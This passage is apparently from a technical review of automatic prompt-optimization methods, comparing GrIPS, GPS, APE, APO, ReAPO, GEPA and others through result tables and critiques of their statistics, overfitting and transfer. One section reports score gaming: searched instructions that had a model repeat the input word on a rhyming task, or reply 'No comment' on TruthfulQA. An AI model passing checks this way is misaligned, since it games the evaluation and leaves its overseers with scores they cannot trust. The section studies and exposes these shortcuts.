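Shi, Chen and colleagues tested the parts of GRACE on TREC, a task that involves sorting questions by type. When five of the six examples were errors, the prompt improved quickly but soon stopped improving. When only one was an error, progress was steadier but slow. The mix of correct and incorrect examples therefore seems to indirectly control step size. The search also levelled off early when every update was accepted or compression was removed.

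The second gate prevents obvious damage by requiring a strict improvement, but it doesn't distinguish small gains from luck. CB has 65 validation examples, so a candidate can pass by getting one more answer right, and GRACE may test dozens of candidates on the same set.

### Local Prompt Optimization: marking what to change

*Local Prompt Optimization* limits where the model can make changes by having it tag the parts that need editing before each rewrite. Each tagged part can have at most five words, and the tags should not cover a whole sentence. The model then writes the new prompt without the tags.

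Jain and Chowdhary added this step to APE with repeated rounds, APO, and PE2. PE2 is a related method that also shows the model earlier feedback and limits the number of changes. GPT-4o wrote the prompts for gpt-3.5-turbo. Each search started from the prompt "Let's think step by step" and lasted three steps.

| Method | GSM8K, whole prompt (%) | GSM8K, marked parts (%) | MultiArith, whole prompt (%) | MultiArith, marked parts (%) |
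|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | 77.7 | 78.0 | 93.2 | 96.2 |
| APO | 77.7 | 79.7 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| PE2 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 | 97.5 |

Marking improved all six results, by 1.5 points on average. APO found its best prompt after 2 steps instead of 4, and PE2 after 2 instead of 2.5. For APE, the recorded number of steps rose from 2.5 to 4, even though the searches had only three steps. On BIG-Bench, the researchers recorded a 4 when no new prompt beat the seed. If a 4 means the same here, APE with marking kept the seed prompt on both tasks, and its 3-point gain on MultiArith came from keeping that prompt.

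The paper's example of a local edit replaces most of the prompt. The model tagged "think" and "step by step", four of the seed prompt's five words, and replaced them with two new sentences about reading the problem and checking each calculation. A prompt this short has little text for a local edit to preserve.

Marking makes more sense for long prompts. The paper also reports a 6% improvement on a company prompt of 8,000 tokens that chooses which software tool should handle a request. In such a prompt, a change to the instructions for one tool should leave the others unchanged. But the model still writes out the whole prompt again, and the method does not check that it copied the unmarked text correctly. The paper reports overfitting too, with scores close to 99% on the development set in some cases.

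### Whether this brings GrIPS back

These methods return to making limited changes to an existing prompt, as GrIPS does, and several also keep a change only if the score improves. The main difference from GrIPS is that a language model chooses the edit and can write new text, so the search can add a missing rule.

| Method | What chooses the edit | Limit on one step | How the limit works |
|---|---|---|---|
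| GrIPS | Random choice | One phrase operation | The program makes the edit |
| GPO | A language model | A falling number of words | The request states it |
| *DLPO* | A language model | A number of sentences | The request states it |
| *Local Prompt Optimization* | A language model | Marked parts of up to five words | The request states it |
| *SkillOpt* | A language model | A few edits of any length | The program applies only the top-ranked edits |
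| GRACE | A language model | None | The program rejects updates that don't raise the score |

A limit stated in a request works only if the model follows it, which a program can check with little computation. *POaaS* (2026), which improves prompts for small models on users' devices, rejects any edit that changes the wording by more than a set amount. It also limits how much the prompt can grow, and leaves a prompt alone if it already looks good. But as the Liar example shows, a limit on wording can block a harmless paraphrase and still allow an edit that reverses the labels.

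Hazman and colleagues divide the prompt into numbered pieces, and their program controls which pieces each operation changes, even when a language model does the paraphrasing. This protects the rest of the prompt, but the method, like GrIPS, cannot add information.

*SkillOpt* comes closest to combining the advantages of both approaches, since a model decides what to write and the program controls how many edits to apply. Its results, like GPO's, suggest that limiting edits helps modestly. Neither experiment compares the model's choices with random choices among the same edits, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from letting a model choose the edit.

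## Results when the methods are run side by side

No published study seems to have run GrIPS, GPS, APE and APO on the same tasks with the same model. The evidence comes from partial comparisons, mostly in papers that introduce one of these methods or a newer one. There seems to be only one direct test of GPS against GrIPS, but several of APE against APO. Many of these tests used a simplified version of the older method.

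### GPS against GrIPS

Xu and colleagues ran both GrIPS and GPS on T0, using the same ten tasks and handwritten prompts, 32 labeled examples per task and three random samples of examples.

| Task | GrIPS (%) | GPS (%) | GPS's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 33.09 | 38.85 | +5.76 |
| CB | 76.55 | 80.12 | +3.57 |
| RTE | 81.71 | 84.22 | +2.51 |
| WSC | 61.47 | 63.62 | +2.15 |
| COPA | 91.75 | 93.50 | +1.75 |
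| Winogrande | 58.11 | 59.59 | +1.48 |
| WiC | 57.03 | 57.65 | +0.62 |
| ANLI R1 | 44.41 | 44.06 | −0.35 |
| ANLI R3 | 42.96 | 41.51 | −1.45 |
| ANLI R2 | 39.57 | 38.10 | −1.47 |
| **Average** | **58.66** | **60.12** | **+1.46** |

GPS scored higher on seven tasks and GrIPS on the three ANLI sets. HellaSwag accounts for about 0.6 points of GPS's average lead, and on the other nine tasks the lead averages 1.0 point. GPS's average score varied more between samples, with a standard deviation of 1.40 points against 0.35 for GrIPS. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so the lead is less than two standard errors. With only three samples, chance could produce a lead of that size.

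The setup probably favored GPS. GrIPS normally uses 100 examples, and its gains shrank sharply when Prasad and colleagues gave it only 20. The scoring matters too, because each score is an average over all the prompts a method returned, and both methods returned the same number. GPS can fill its final group with several versions of one good prompt. GrIPS edits a single instruction at a time, so if Xu and colleagues started one search from each handwritten prompt, edited versions of even the weakest prompts stayed in the average. Comparing the best prompt from each method would have avoided this.

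GPS's lead probably doesn't come from making more model calls. Xu and colleagues' estimate for GPS assumes five handwritten prompts, and they give no estimate for GrIPS. Ten full rounds of GrIPS from each of five prompts, with 32 examples, would take 8,000 calls, compared with 5,760 to score the candidates in GPS. But GrIPS often stops early, so it may have made fewer than 8,000.

Changing the proposal step within GPS affected scores more than switching between GPS and GrIPS. In the separate test of proposal steps, gap-filling scored one point below GrIPS, and continuation with T5 scored three points above it. This suggests that GPS outperforms GrIPS more because of a good paraphrasing model than because of its population of prompts.

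### APO against paraphrases and phrase edits

Pryzant and colleagues compared the methods on four classification tasks with gpt-3.5-turbo. APO scored 3.9% higher than a paraphrase search based on APE and 8.2% higher than GrIPS-style phrase edits. Its lead stayed about the same when they varied the number of tests per candidate from 12 to 50. They also gave the same number of examples and errors to AutoGPT, an open-source agent that decides how to improve its own answers. After six turns, AutoGPT had made the seed prompts for the Jailbreak and Sarcasm tasks worse.

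The first two baselines only approximate the methods they represent. Pryzant and colleagues replaced GrIPS with a phrase editor trained by reinforcement learning. They argued that the editor's score suggests an upper bound for GrIPS, because a trained editor should explore the same edits more efficiently than a search that tries them and keeps the best.

That argument could be wrong. The editor has to learn which edits work, and each task had only 50 development examples. GrIPS doesn't need to learn this, because it tests each edit directly. On Ethos and Sarcasm, the trained editor hardly improved on the seed prompt, and GrIPS might have done better.

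The APE baseline omitted APE's defining step, writing instructions from solved examples. It only paraphrased existing prompts, so it was closer to GPS, which Pryzant and colleagues cited but did not run. Pryzant and colleagues matched the number of paraphrases to the number of APO candidates, but only APO's proposal model received labeled examples. APO's 3.9% lead therefore measures the combined benefit of examples and criticism over paraphrasing. It does not show whether criticism works better than APE's own way of using examples.

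The seed prompts also limited paraphrasing because they contained little detail about the task. The one for Sarcasm was "Is this tweet sarcastic?", and rewording that question does not explain what the annotators counted as sarcasm.

Pryzant and colleagues also included the paraphrase search in their experiment with 12 repeated searches per task. The table shows average accuracy, with standard errors in brackets.

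| Task | Paraphrase search (%) | APO (%) | APO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 76 (0.9) | 81 (0.6) | 5 |
| Liar | 62 (0.7) | 64 (0.5) | 2 |
| Ethos | 94 (0.1) | 95 (0.3) | 1 |
| Sarcasm | 86 (0.2) | 87 (0.3) | 1 |

This is better evidence than the main results, which rest on three trials. All four leads are more than twice their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to luck in the search. But on Ethos and Sarcasm, a lead of one point is only one or two answers in a test of 150 examples. APO had a large advantage only on Jailbreak, a new task that Pryzant and colleagues created, so the model may have known less about it in advance.

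### APE against APO on two small models

Guo and colleagues reran APE and APO as baselines for EvoPrompt, with Alpaca 7B as the target model. They ran APE on seven datasets but APO only on the four with two labels. Dziuba and colleagues used the same seven datasets in 2026 with Qwen2.5 7B. Both groups ran each method three times.

| Task | APE, Alpaca (%) | APO, Alpaca (%) | APE, Qwen (%) | APO, Qwen (%) |
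|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 93.45 | 93.87 | 91.23 | 93.71 |
| CR, customer reviews | 91.13 | 91.20 | 92.87 | 93.48 |
| MR, film reviews | 89.98 | 89.85 | 89.90 | 89.97 |
| Subj, subjective or objective | 64.18 | 70.55 | 73.92 | 69.80 |
| SST-5, film reviews with five grades | 46.32 | – | 49.37 | 53.94 |
| AG's News, news topics | 71.76 | – | 82.58 | 83.73 |
| TREC, types of question | 58.73 | – | 77.07 | 71.30 |

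With Alpaca, APO and APE nearly tied on the first three tasks, where a handwritten instruction already scored between 89% and 94%. On Subj, where a handwritten instruction scored 49.75%, about the level of guessing, APO beat APE by 6.4 points. The standard deviation over the three runs was about one point for APO and 0.6 for APE, so the lead is much larger than the variation between runs.

However, APO started from the best handwritten prompt, while APE started from a population the same size as EvoPrompt's. APE was also allowed the same number of calls as EvoPrompt, about 20,000 per task, but Guo and colleagues don't report a figure for APO. The main experiment ran for ten rounds. In a separate single run of 15 rounds, APE reached 67.20% on Subj, so stopping early may account for part of its deficit.

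With Qwen, APE led on Subj by 4.1 points. This reversal may be luck, because APO's three runs had a standard deviation of almost six points. APE's 5.8-point lead on TREC and APO's 2.5-point lead on SST-2 are more reliable.

With Qwen, APE averaged 79.56% across all seven tasks, APO averaged 79.42%, and GRACE, which accepts only rewrites that raise the score, averaged 79.55%. The three methods write prompts in very different ways, but their averages differ by less than 0.2 points. They beat the better of two sets of handwritten instructions, which averaged 78.31%, by only a little over a point. The choice of method could still change the score on a single task by several points, but these results give no rule for predicting which method will do best.

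### APE against APO with stronger proposal models

Tang and colleagues reran APE and APO as baselines for GPO, which limits the number of changed words, and found very little difference between them. GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts and Llama 2 7B answered them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, APE scored 32.94% and APO 32.97%. They scored within 0.4 points of each other on three of the four other benchmarks. APE led by 1.6 points on the fourth, WebNLG, a task of turning structured facts into text.

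They also tried two proposal models with five target models on four BIG-Bench tasks. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Target model | APE, GPT-3.5 writing (%) | APO, GPT-3.5 writing (%) | APE, GPT-4 writing (%) | APO, GPT-4 writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 7B | 20.61 | 19.97 | 20.29 | 22.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.01 | 40.34 | 39.98 | 39.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.65 | 41.79 | 42.96 | 43.67 |
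| GPT-3.5 | 63.63 | 63.96 | 64.38 | 64.55 |
| GPT-4 | 74.71 | 74.13 | 74.13 | 74.56 |

APO led for two of the five target models when GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts, and for four when GPT-4 did. This would fit the idea that useful criticism requires a strong model. But most of the leads are under one point, and Tang and colleagues do not report the spread across the three runs.

Both reruns also seem simpler than the original methods. APE again only made variants of existing prompts. Three of the APO scores in the table (40.34, 39.56 and 64.55) are identical to scores that Tang and colleagues report for a setting of their own search loop in which the model receives the current prompt, its score and written feedback. That loop keeps only the best prompt at each step, so the APO rerun probably had neither the beam search nor the bandit rule, both of which improved APO in the original experiments.

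Tang and colleagues used the same loop for a cleaner test of written feedback. They compared showing the model a prompt and its score with showing it feedback as well, using three pairs of models and five ways of presenting earlier prompts. Feedback lowered the average score in all 15 comparisons, by a mean of 0.65 points. They suggest that the models' limited ability to reflect on their errors led to inaccurate changes. The proposal models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the result may not hold for current models.

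Tang and colleagues also measured the gain in accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard per dollar spent on model calls, and concluded that GPO was more effective and cheaper than earlier methods. APE and APO each gained about 2.4 points over a prompt with no instruction, so the difference between them on this measure comes almost entirely from the cost of the search.

### Mixing proposal steps in one search

*GAAPO* (Sécheresse, Guilbert-Ly and Villedieu de Torcy, 2025) combines several methods in a genetic search. A typical generation has 50 prompts. Random rewriting produces 40% of the new ones, using eight kinds of change such as assigning the model a role or shortening the prompt. APO's feedback step and OPRO produce 20% each. Crossover and adding solved examples produce 10% each.

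GAAPO scores and selects all candidates the same way. This removes a common problem in comparing complete methods, which is that their selection rules can also affect the results. Shi, Yang and colleagues found that changing only the selection rule could nearly erase APO's lead over APE. GAAPO does not include APE's generation from examples, GrIPS's phrase edits or GPS, so it provides evidence only about APO among the four methods.

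The table shows results with GPT-4o mini as the target model and DeepSeek-R1 writing the prompts. In the hate speech task, the target model must identify the exact set of categories that apply to a comment. The other three tasks use difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Seed prompt (%) | APO (%) | OPRO (%) | Random rewriting (%) | GAAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech categories | 28 | 44 | 38 | 40 | 46 |
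| Engineering | 39 | 45 | 44 | 43 | 48 |
| Business | 72 | 73 | 76 | 73.5 | 74 |
| GPQA, science | 38 | 42 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

GAAPO beat APO on every task, but only by one to three points. Sécheresse and colleagues mix up the labels for validation and test scores. The table probably shows test scores, because the test sets had up to 200 examples and the score of 73.5% equals 147 correct answers out of 200. On 200 examples, a two-point lead is four answers. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated searches.

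The lead was larger, 46% to 38%, with Llama 3 8B as the target model on the hate speech task. APO's final prompt defined hate speech and each of its categories. GAAPO's was an instruction to act as a team made up of a critic, a problem solver and an expert reviewer.

Within the mixed search, APO produced strong improvements on its parent prompts in the first generations but few later. The best median scores came from adding solved examples (about 57%) and from OPRO (about 55%), while APO's candidates varied widely. Sécheresse and colleagues therefore suggest using APO early in a search. But later parents are harder to improve by any method, so falling gains alone do not show that a proposal step has stopped being useful.

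### Better instructions or more examples

TATRA, the method that Dziuba and colleagues introduced, does not search for an instruction at all. For each new input, it works as follows:

1. A model invents 16 solved examples, divided evenly among the labels.
2. The model paraphrases the input ten times.
3. The target model answers the original and the ten paraphrases, with the examples in the prompt.
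4. After 15 repetitions, the program takes a majority vote over all 165 answers.

TATRA averaged 84.19% on the seven classification tasks with Qwen2.5 7B as both models. That was almost five points higher than APE and APO, although TATRA used no labeled examples. Most of the advantage came from TREC and Subj. APO did slightly better on the customer reviews.

Dziuba and colleagues conclude that good examples for each input can matter more than a long search for one prompt. Their results only partly support this, because TATRA also benefits from voting. A fairer test would also run APE's and APO's prompts on paraphrased inputs and take a vote over the target model's answers. A finished APE or APO prompt also needs only one call per input, fewer than TATRA.

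The results on other tasks are mixed. TATRA solved about 95% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 83% for APE. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, both scored about 46%. Invented examples probably help a model use what it learned in training, but they cannot supply missing medical facts.

### Newer methods and newer baselines

Some of the latest comparisons leave out all four early methods. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) compares its method, Forge, with three other recent optimizers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and ACE. MIPROv2 searches for instructions and solved examples together, and ACE builds up a structured list of advice. GPT-5.5 improved the prompts. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks for two target models.

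| Method | Qwen3.5 35B (%) | Qwen3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 55.66 | 36.88 |
| MIPROv2 | 63.36 | 43.55 |
| GEPA | 65.33 | 45.59 |
| ACE | 67.26 | 43.76 |
| Forge | 72.18 | 50.97 |

Forge extends APO's idea of learning from errors by also using those errors to create training examples. In one test, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, but it missed one because it read only the first page of results. It later made the same mistake with payment requests on Venmo. Forge recorded both as the same kind of failure, failing to search every page.

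When the validation score stops rising, a model writes new tasks around such failures. Some require the same correction in a new setting, some are cases where the correction would be wrong, some change the one condition that decides the right answer, and some add distracting information. A second model checks each task before the search can use it.

The added examples accounted for much of the gain. With the larger target model, Forge's prompt search alone reached 64.17%. Adding examples based on random training tasks lowered this to 62.38%, while examples based on recorded failures and the four kinds of variation raised it to 72.18%. Forge's examples also improved the three rival optimizers' scores by 2 to 9 points on all three benchmarks where Yuan and Qian tried them.

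When two methods tie in the older comparisons, the reason may be that their examples lack useful information, since a proposal model cannot learn from a kind of error that its examples never reveal. Better examples might also help APE and APO, but Yuan and Qian did not test either method.

### What each comparison can establish

| Comparison | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
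| GPS and GrIPS, Xu and colleagues | GPS had a small average lead on T0 with 32 examples | Which method finds the better single prompt, or how GrIPS does with 100 examples |
| APO and paraphrasing, Pryzant and colleagues | Examples and criticism add something to rewording a quick draft | Whether APO beats APE's generation from examples |
| APO and phrase edits, Pryzant and colleagues | APO beat one trained phrase editor | How GrIPS would have scored |
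| APE and APO, Guo and colleagues | APO did much better on one task where the handwritten instruction was poor | The result with equal starting prompts and budgets |
| APE and APO, Dziuba and colleagues | Neither method had an overall advantage on seven tasks with Qwen2.5 7B | Which method suits a new task or a much larger model |
| APE and APO, Tang and colleagues | Paraphrasing and a simple feedback loop gave similar results with ten pairs of models | How the complete methods compare |
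| APO and GAAPO, Sécheresse and colleagues | A mixture of proposal steps scored slightly higher than APO alone | Whether the lead would survive repeated searches |
| Forge and recent optimizers, Yuan and Qian | Examples built from failures improve several recent optimizers | How any of the four early methods performs on current models |

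## Overfitting, unstable results and transfer

A prompt that scores highest in a search can still perform poorly in use. It may suit only the examples used for scoring, or score well without doing the task. Its high score may come from one lucky run, and it may not work on another task or model.

### When to stop a search

A prompt overfits when it improves on the examples used in the search but not on new ones. Pryzant and colleagues checked for this by measuring APO's test score after each step. On all four datasets, the score peaked at about three steps, although a search normally runs for six. On Jailbreak and Liar, the score rose quickly and then stayed roughly level, while on Ethos and Sarcasm it changed little.

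The APO paper suggests that the later prompts may fit the development examples too closely, or that the search may get stuck. Development scores that kept rising would point to overfitting and flat ones to a stuck search, but the paper's learning curves show only test scores.

Longer searches have the same problem. *APO-DD* (2026) optimizes prompts for separating overlapping conversations in a group chat. With Qwen3.5 9B, the test score did not rise steadily over 100,000 calls. In longer runs, however, some validation scores improved again after a long plateau, so stopping at the first plateau can miss a better prompt.

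A validation set can reveal overfitting, but its scores are noisy too. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent takes notes on which changes worked and uses the whole history to choose the final prompt. In one case it chose a prompt it had never validated, which scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, against 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The paper treats this as a sign that the agent's notes were a better guide than validation scores, but the difference is only four correct answers.

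### Earning points without doing the task

In APE's rhyming task, the model must give a word that rhymes with the input. Four of the five instructions that APE selected were to repeat the input word. These repetitions were scored as correct because every word rhymes with itself. A separate test set could not expose this flaw, since it used the same scoring.

When Zhou and colleagues added solved examples after the instructions APE had selected, accuracy fell on rhyming and two other tasks. They suspected that these instructions had overfitted to prompts without examples. On the rhyming task, the examples would have shown real rhymes and so contradicted the instruction.

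A similar shortcut appeared on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to draw out common misconceptions. APE searched for instructions using 100 of the questions, and automated judges decided whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Some instructions made the answers very truthful by getting the model to reply "No comment", which avoids false statements but is rarely useful.

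Scoring instructions for truthfulness and informativeness together helped. APE's instructions then produced answers with both qualities more than 40% of the time, compared with 30% for a human-written prompt that had not been carefully chosen. The best instructions still tended to favor one quality at the expense of the other. Unlike GrIPS's incoherent prompts, instructions to repeat a word or decline to comment are easy to recognize as shortcuts, so reading the winning prompt is a useful check here.

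### ReAPO: one agent and repeated evaluations

*Simplicity is Enough* introduces ReAPO, in which a single agent runs the whole search:

1. The agent runs the target system on every training example.
2. It examines up to 15 of the worst results and compares the system's reasoning with the reference solution, if there is one, or the expected answer.
3. It sorts the errors by type and makes targeted edits to the prompts.
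4. It runs the system again and normally restores the earlier prompts if the score has fallen.

After five rounds, or six on IFBench, ReAPO returns the prompts with the best training score. It needs few runs because it keeps only one lineage of prompts and uses no validation set. With 150 training examples, five rounds and the initial evaluation take 900 runs.

The table shows results with GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model. The scores are averages of five runs.

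| Benchmark | Original prompts (%) | ReAPO, GPT-4.1 Mini writing (%) | ReAPO, GPT-5 writing (%) | ReAPO's runs | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.3 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 900 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 43.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 | 900 | 7,051 |
| AIME | 46.7 | 50.7 | 54.0 | 270 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 59.0 | 61.6 | 61.8 | 726 | 1,839 |
| IFBench | 48.4 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 1,050 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.5 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 666 | 2,426 |

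GEPA needed 2.5 to 7.8 times as many runs as ReAPO, and its six searches cost $64.50, compared with $17.40 for ReAPO's. When GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the prompts, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals largely overlapped on five benchmarks, and GEPA did better on PUPA. When GPT-5 wrote them, ReAPO was clearly ahead on HoVer, AIME and PUPA. All the paper's authors work for UiPath, which sells agent software.

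The paper also warns that a single run on a small benchmark can change which method appears better. AIME, for example, has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. With Qwen3.5 9B as both proposal and target model, the original prompt averaged 63.0% (interval 59.7 to 66.3) and GEPA's prompt averaged 60.7% (56.7 to 63.3). A single evaluation of each could easily have put GEPA's prompt ahead.

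In the GPT-4.1 Mini comparison, the researchers tested each of GEPA's published prompts five times. GEPA's intervals therefore measure how much the target model's answers vary, but not how much the prompt might change if the search were run again.

### Mistakes that a search inherits

The researchers also tested ReAPO and GEPA on five company tasks, with GPT-5 in both roles. On a task of advising on rejected insurance claims, ReAPO raised the score from 57.3% to 80.2%, but GEPA reached 90.3%. After an early ReAPO edit, the prompt told the agent to give its answer as plain text, but the system required the agent to submit it through a tool. Every later prompt kept this mistake, and some runs ended without a scored answer. When the researchers made every run end with a submitted answer, the same ReAPO prompt scored 94.4%.

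GEPA had a similar problem with product questions, where its prompt lowered the score from 83.7% to 73.3%. With forced submission, GEPA's prompt scored 85.2% and the original 84.4%, so most of the apparent drop came from unsubmitted answers rather than worse ones.

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, so it can continue from a different version after a bad edit, but it can still struggle if the seed prompt is faulty. When Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a defective GSM8K prompt in *Reflection in the Dark*, accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own method uses separate agents to propose a cause of failure and to rewrite the prompt, and it labels each proposed cause so that people can follow the search.

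ReAPO chose prompts by their training scores. It showed no systematic overfitting on the public benchmarks, but it overfit on one company task, routing customer requests to the right specialist. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model, its prompt improved the training score but lowered the test score from 79.8% to 76.3%.

### What the proposal model already knows

In another experiment, the researchers gave ReAPO's agent only the total score after each round, without details of the errors. The table shows the results with GPT-5 writing the prompts and GPT-4.1 Mini as the target.

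| Task | Original prompts (%) | Total score only (%) | Full details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| HoVer | 43.9 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| Company: database queries | 70.7 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| Company: insurance claims | 66.6 | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Company: scheduling meetings | 51.4 | 36.1 | 71.1 |

GPT-5 wrote good prompts for the two public benchmarks without seeing any errors, but GPT-4.1 Mini could not. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Mini reached 68.5% when it was given error details, but kept the original prompt when it was given only the total score. *Simplicity is Enough* suggests that strong models learned the patterns of public benchmarks during training.

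The company tasks support a broader explanation, that GPT-5 may know how to do common kinds of task without having seen the benchmarks. Hiding the details lowered scores by less than one point on database queries and product questions, even though these test sets were private. In either case, tests on familiar tasks can understate the value of reading errors. On meeting scheduling, by contrast, access to the details raised the score by 35 points.

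### How often a search helps

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six methods three times each on four tasks with Claude Haiku. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored lower than a plain prompt without solved examples.

The comparison to a coin flip is a little misleading, because the results depended on the task. On one task, all six methods beat the plain prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If every run on that task improved the score, about 65% of runs on the other three tasks made it worse.

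Results were poorer with Amazon Nova Lite. Of the 24 combinations of method and task, seven scored above the plain prompt, three matched it and 14 scored below it. No task improved with all six methods. APE's changes were all small, from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.7. The largest loss was 4.4 points, from a method modeled on DSPy.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that optimization helps only when a task rewards a form of answer that the model can produce but does not use by default. For example, if one-sentence summaries score higher but the model normally writes a paragraph, a better instruction can easily fix this. They propose a ten-minute test for this kind of room for improvement before a full search.

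They also tried to make the search more reliable. PROSE, their own method among the six, bases 70% of a prompt's score on average performance and the rest on consistency and worst-case results, but it was no more robust than simpler methods.

One study of two-agent systems combined ten prompts for one agent with ten for the other. It found no significant evidence that the best prompt for one agent depended on the other's prompt. If this holds more widely, people can optimize each agent's prompt separately.

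### Why some tasks give a clearer signal

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer a statistical explanation for why some tasks are hard to optimize. Suppose a search tries *N* prompts on one question and samples *M* answers with each. If *p* is a prompt's probability of leading to a correct answer, and a bar marks an average over all the prompts, the expected variance of the measured scores is the sum of two parts:

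$$\text{luck} = \frac{N-1}{NM}\,\overline{p(1-p)}, \qquad \text{real differences} = \overline{(p-\bar{p})^2}$$

If 16 prompts are scored on ten answers each, and half have a true accuracy of 40% and half 60%, luck contributes 0.0225 to the variance of their scores and real differences only 0.01. If the true accuracies are 20% and 80%, luck contributes 0.015 and real differences 0.09, so good prompts are much easier to identify.

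Gao and colleagues used 16 system prompts and 128 answers per question to measure how much scores varied because of real differences between prompts and how much because of luck. Real differences had the larger effect on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, while luck had the larger effect on AIME. GEPA and their own search, which trained the proposal model with reinforcement learning, both improved results on IFBench but not on AIME.

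Adding more questions can make it harder to tell real differences between prompts from luck. If one prompt solves question A 80% of the time and question B 40% of the time, and another does the reverse, they differ by 40 points on each question but both average 60%. In the AIME data, real differences between prompts shrank faster than random variation as the number of questions grew. On IFBench, the ratio of real differences to random variation stayed constant because a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with others.

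The p1 method searches on a few questions for which the choice of prompt matters most, two by default. A system prompt optimized on two AIME problems from 2024 also improved results on other reasoning benchmarks. This is compatible with the benefit of larger score sets in GrIPS and GPS, because those results came from classification tasks, where one good description of the labels can help with most inputs.

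A better prompt may exist even when the signal is weak. ReAPO raised AIME scores by 4 to 9 points, depending on the models, perhaps because its agent could read worked solutions.

### Edits that help one task and hurt another

If certain edits reliably helped certain kinds of task, a search could reuse them. Gong and Wen looked for such patterns in prompts that DSPy revised on 11 benchmarks with five models. The two significant associations described earlier are based on GPT-4o's ratings of the prompts. A separate analysis of inserted phrases found two more significant associations in 15 tests.

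| Edit | Kind of task | Change (points) | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or redundant text | Following a sequence of steps | −6.0 | One dataset |
| More requests to monitor one's own reasoning | Following a sequence of steps | +6.2 | The same dataset |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 | Mainly one of two datasets |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 | Two datasets |

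The evidence is weaker than Gong and Wen claim in their abstract, where they call the effects robust and able to generalize across optimization methods. The first two results both come from one task, joining the last letters of words. Before adjustment for other differences between prompts, the reminders were associated with a loss of 27.7 points on one set of arithmetic problems but only 1.9 on the other.

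They also analyzed 17,708 revisions from TextGrad and GEPA, but only for simple features such as length and without the full statistical adjustment. Word count, which they used to check GPT-4o's ratings of redundant text, conflicts with the main result. On the last-letters task, more redundant text was associated with lower accuracy, but more words were associated with a gain of 9.7 points.

The edits that accompanied a change in accuracy may not have caused it. For instance, an optimizer may add reminders mainly when a prompt is already doing badly. When the researchers combined the associations into a score for predicting success on new kinds of task, the predictions were worse than guessing. A table of good and bad edits therefore can't replace testing a prompt on the actual task.

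### Moving a prompt to another model

*Simplicity is Enough* also tested whether prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini work on Qwen3.5 9B. Without any new search, ReAPO's prompts raised Qwen's score from 60.2% to 68.9% on HotpotQA and from 36.9% to 53.5% on HoVer. On AIME, the gain was only two points, well within the confidence intervals.

On PUPA, the change of model reversed the ranking of the methods:

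| Target model | Measure | GEPA's prompt (%) | ReAPO's prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Privacy | 93.9 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Answer quality | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Privacy | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Answer quality | 94.0 | 95.8 |

ReAPO's prompt has separate instructions for protecting private information and for answering well, while GEPA's mixes the two. GPT-4.1 Mini followed GEPA's privacy instructions more closely than ReAPO's, but Qwen followed ReAPO's more closely. Similarly, APE's reasoning phrase helped InstructGPT but not PaLM 2-L. An old prompt is a reasonable starting point for a new model, but several prompts may rank differently on the new model than on the old one.

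### Whether better models still gain

Prasad and colleagues expected searches like GrIPS to help less with models that understand instructions better. In their tests, the gains were largest for GPT-2 XL, smaller for babbage and smallest for curie.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, October 2026) seems at first to support them. It compared four ways of prompting GPT-4o mini on six datasets, with 200 test questions each. Its optimizer resembled PE2 and used errors to rewrite prompts for up to three rounds. The table shows average accuracy by number of labeled examples.

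| Method | 100 examples (%) | 200 examples (%) | 300 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no examples used | 74.50 | 74.50 | 74.50 |
| Optimized prompt | 74.08 | 74.25 | 74.00 |
| All the examples in the prompt | 76.92 | 77.83 | 76.92 |
| The five most similar examples in the prompt | 75.75 | 77.25 | 78.33 |

The optimized prompts gave three to six fewer correct answers out of 1,200 than the plain ones, which is practically no difference. Putting the examples in the prompt worked better on average than using them to rewrite it. But GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and also wrote the new prompts, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Krazius and colleagues also ran each setup only once and tested significance only for the leading setups on each dataset.

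ReAPO's results on two newer models are mixed. Each Qwen3.5 model optimized its own prompts:

| Benchmark | Gain, 9 billion parameters (points) | Gain, 122 billion parameters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| HoVer | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| AIME | 9.0 | 4.0 |

The larger model gained less on two benchmarks and more on the third. It probably also wrote better prompts, which could offset a smaller need for them.

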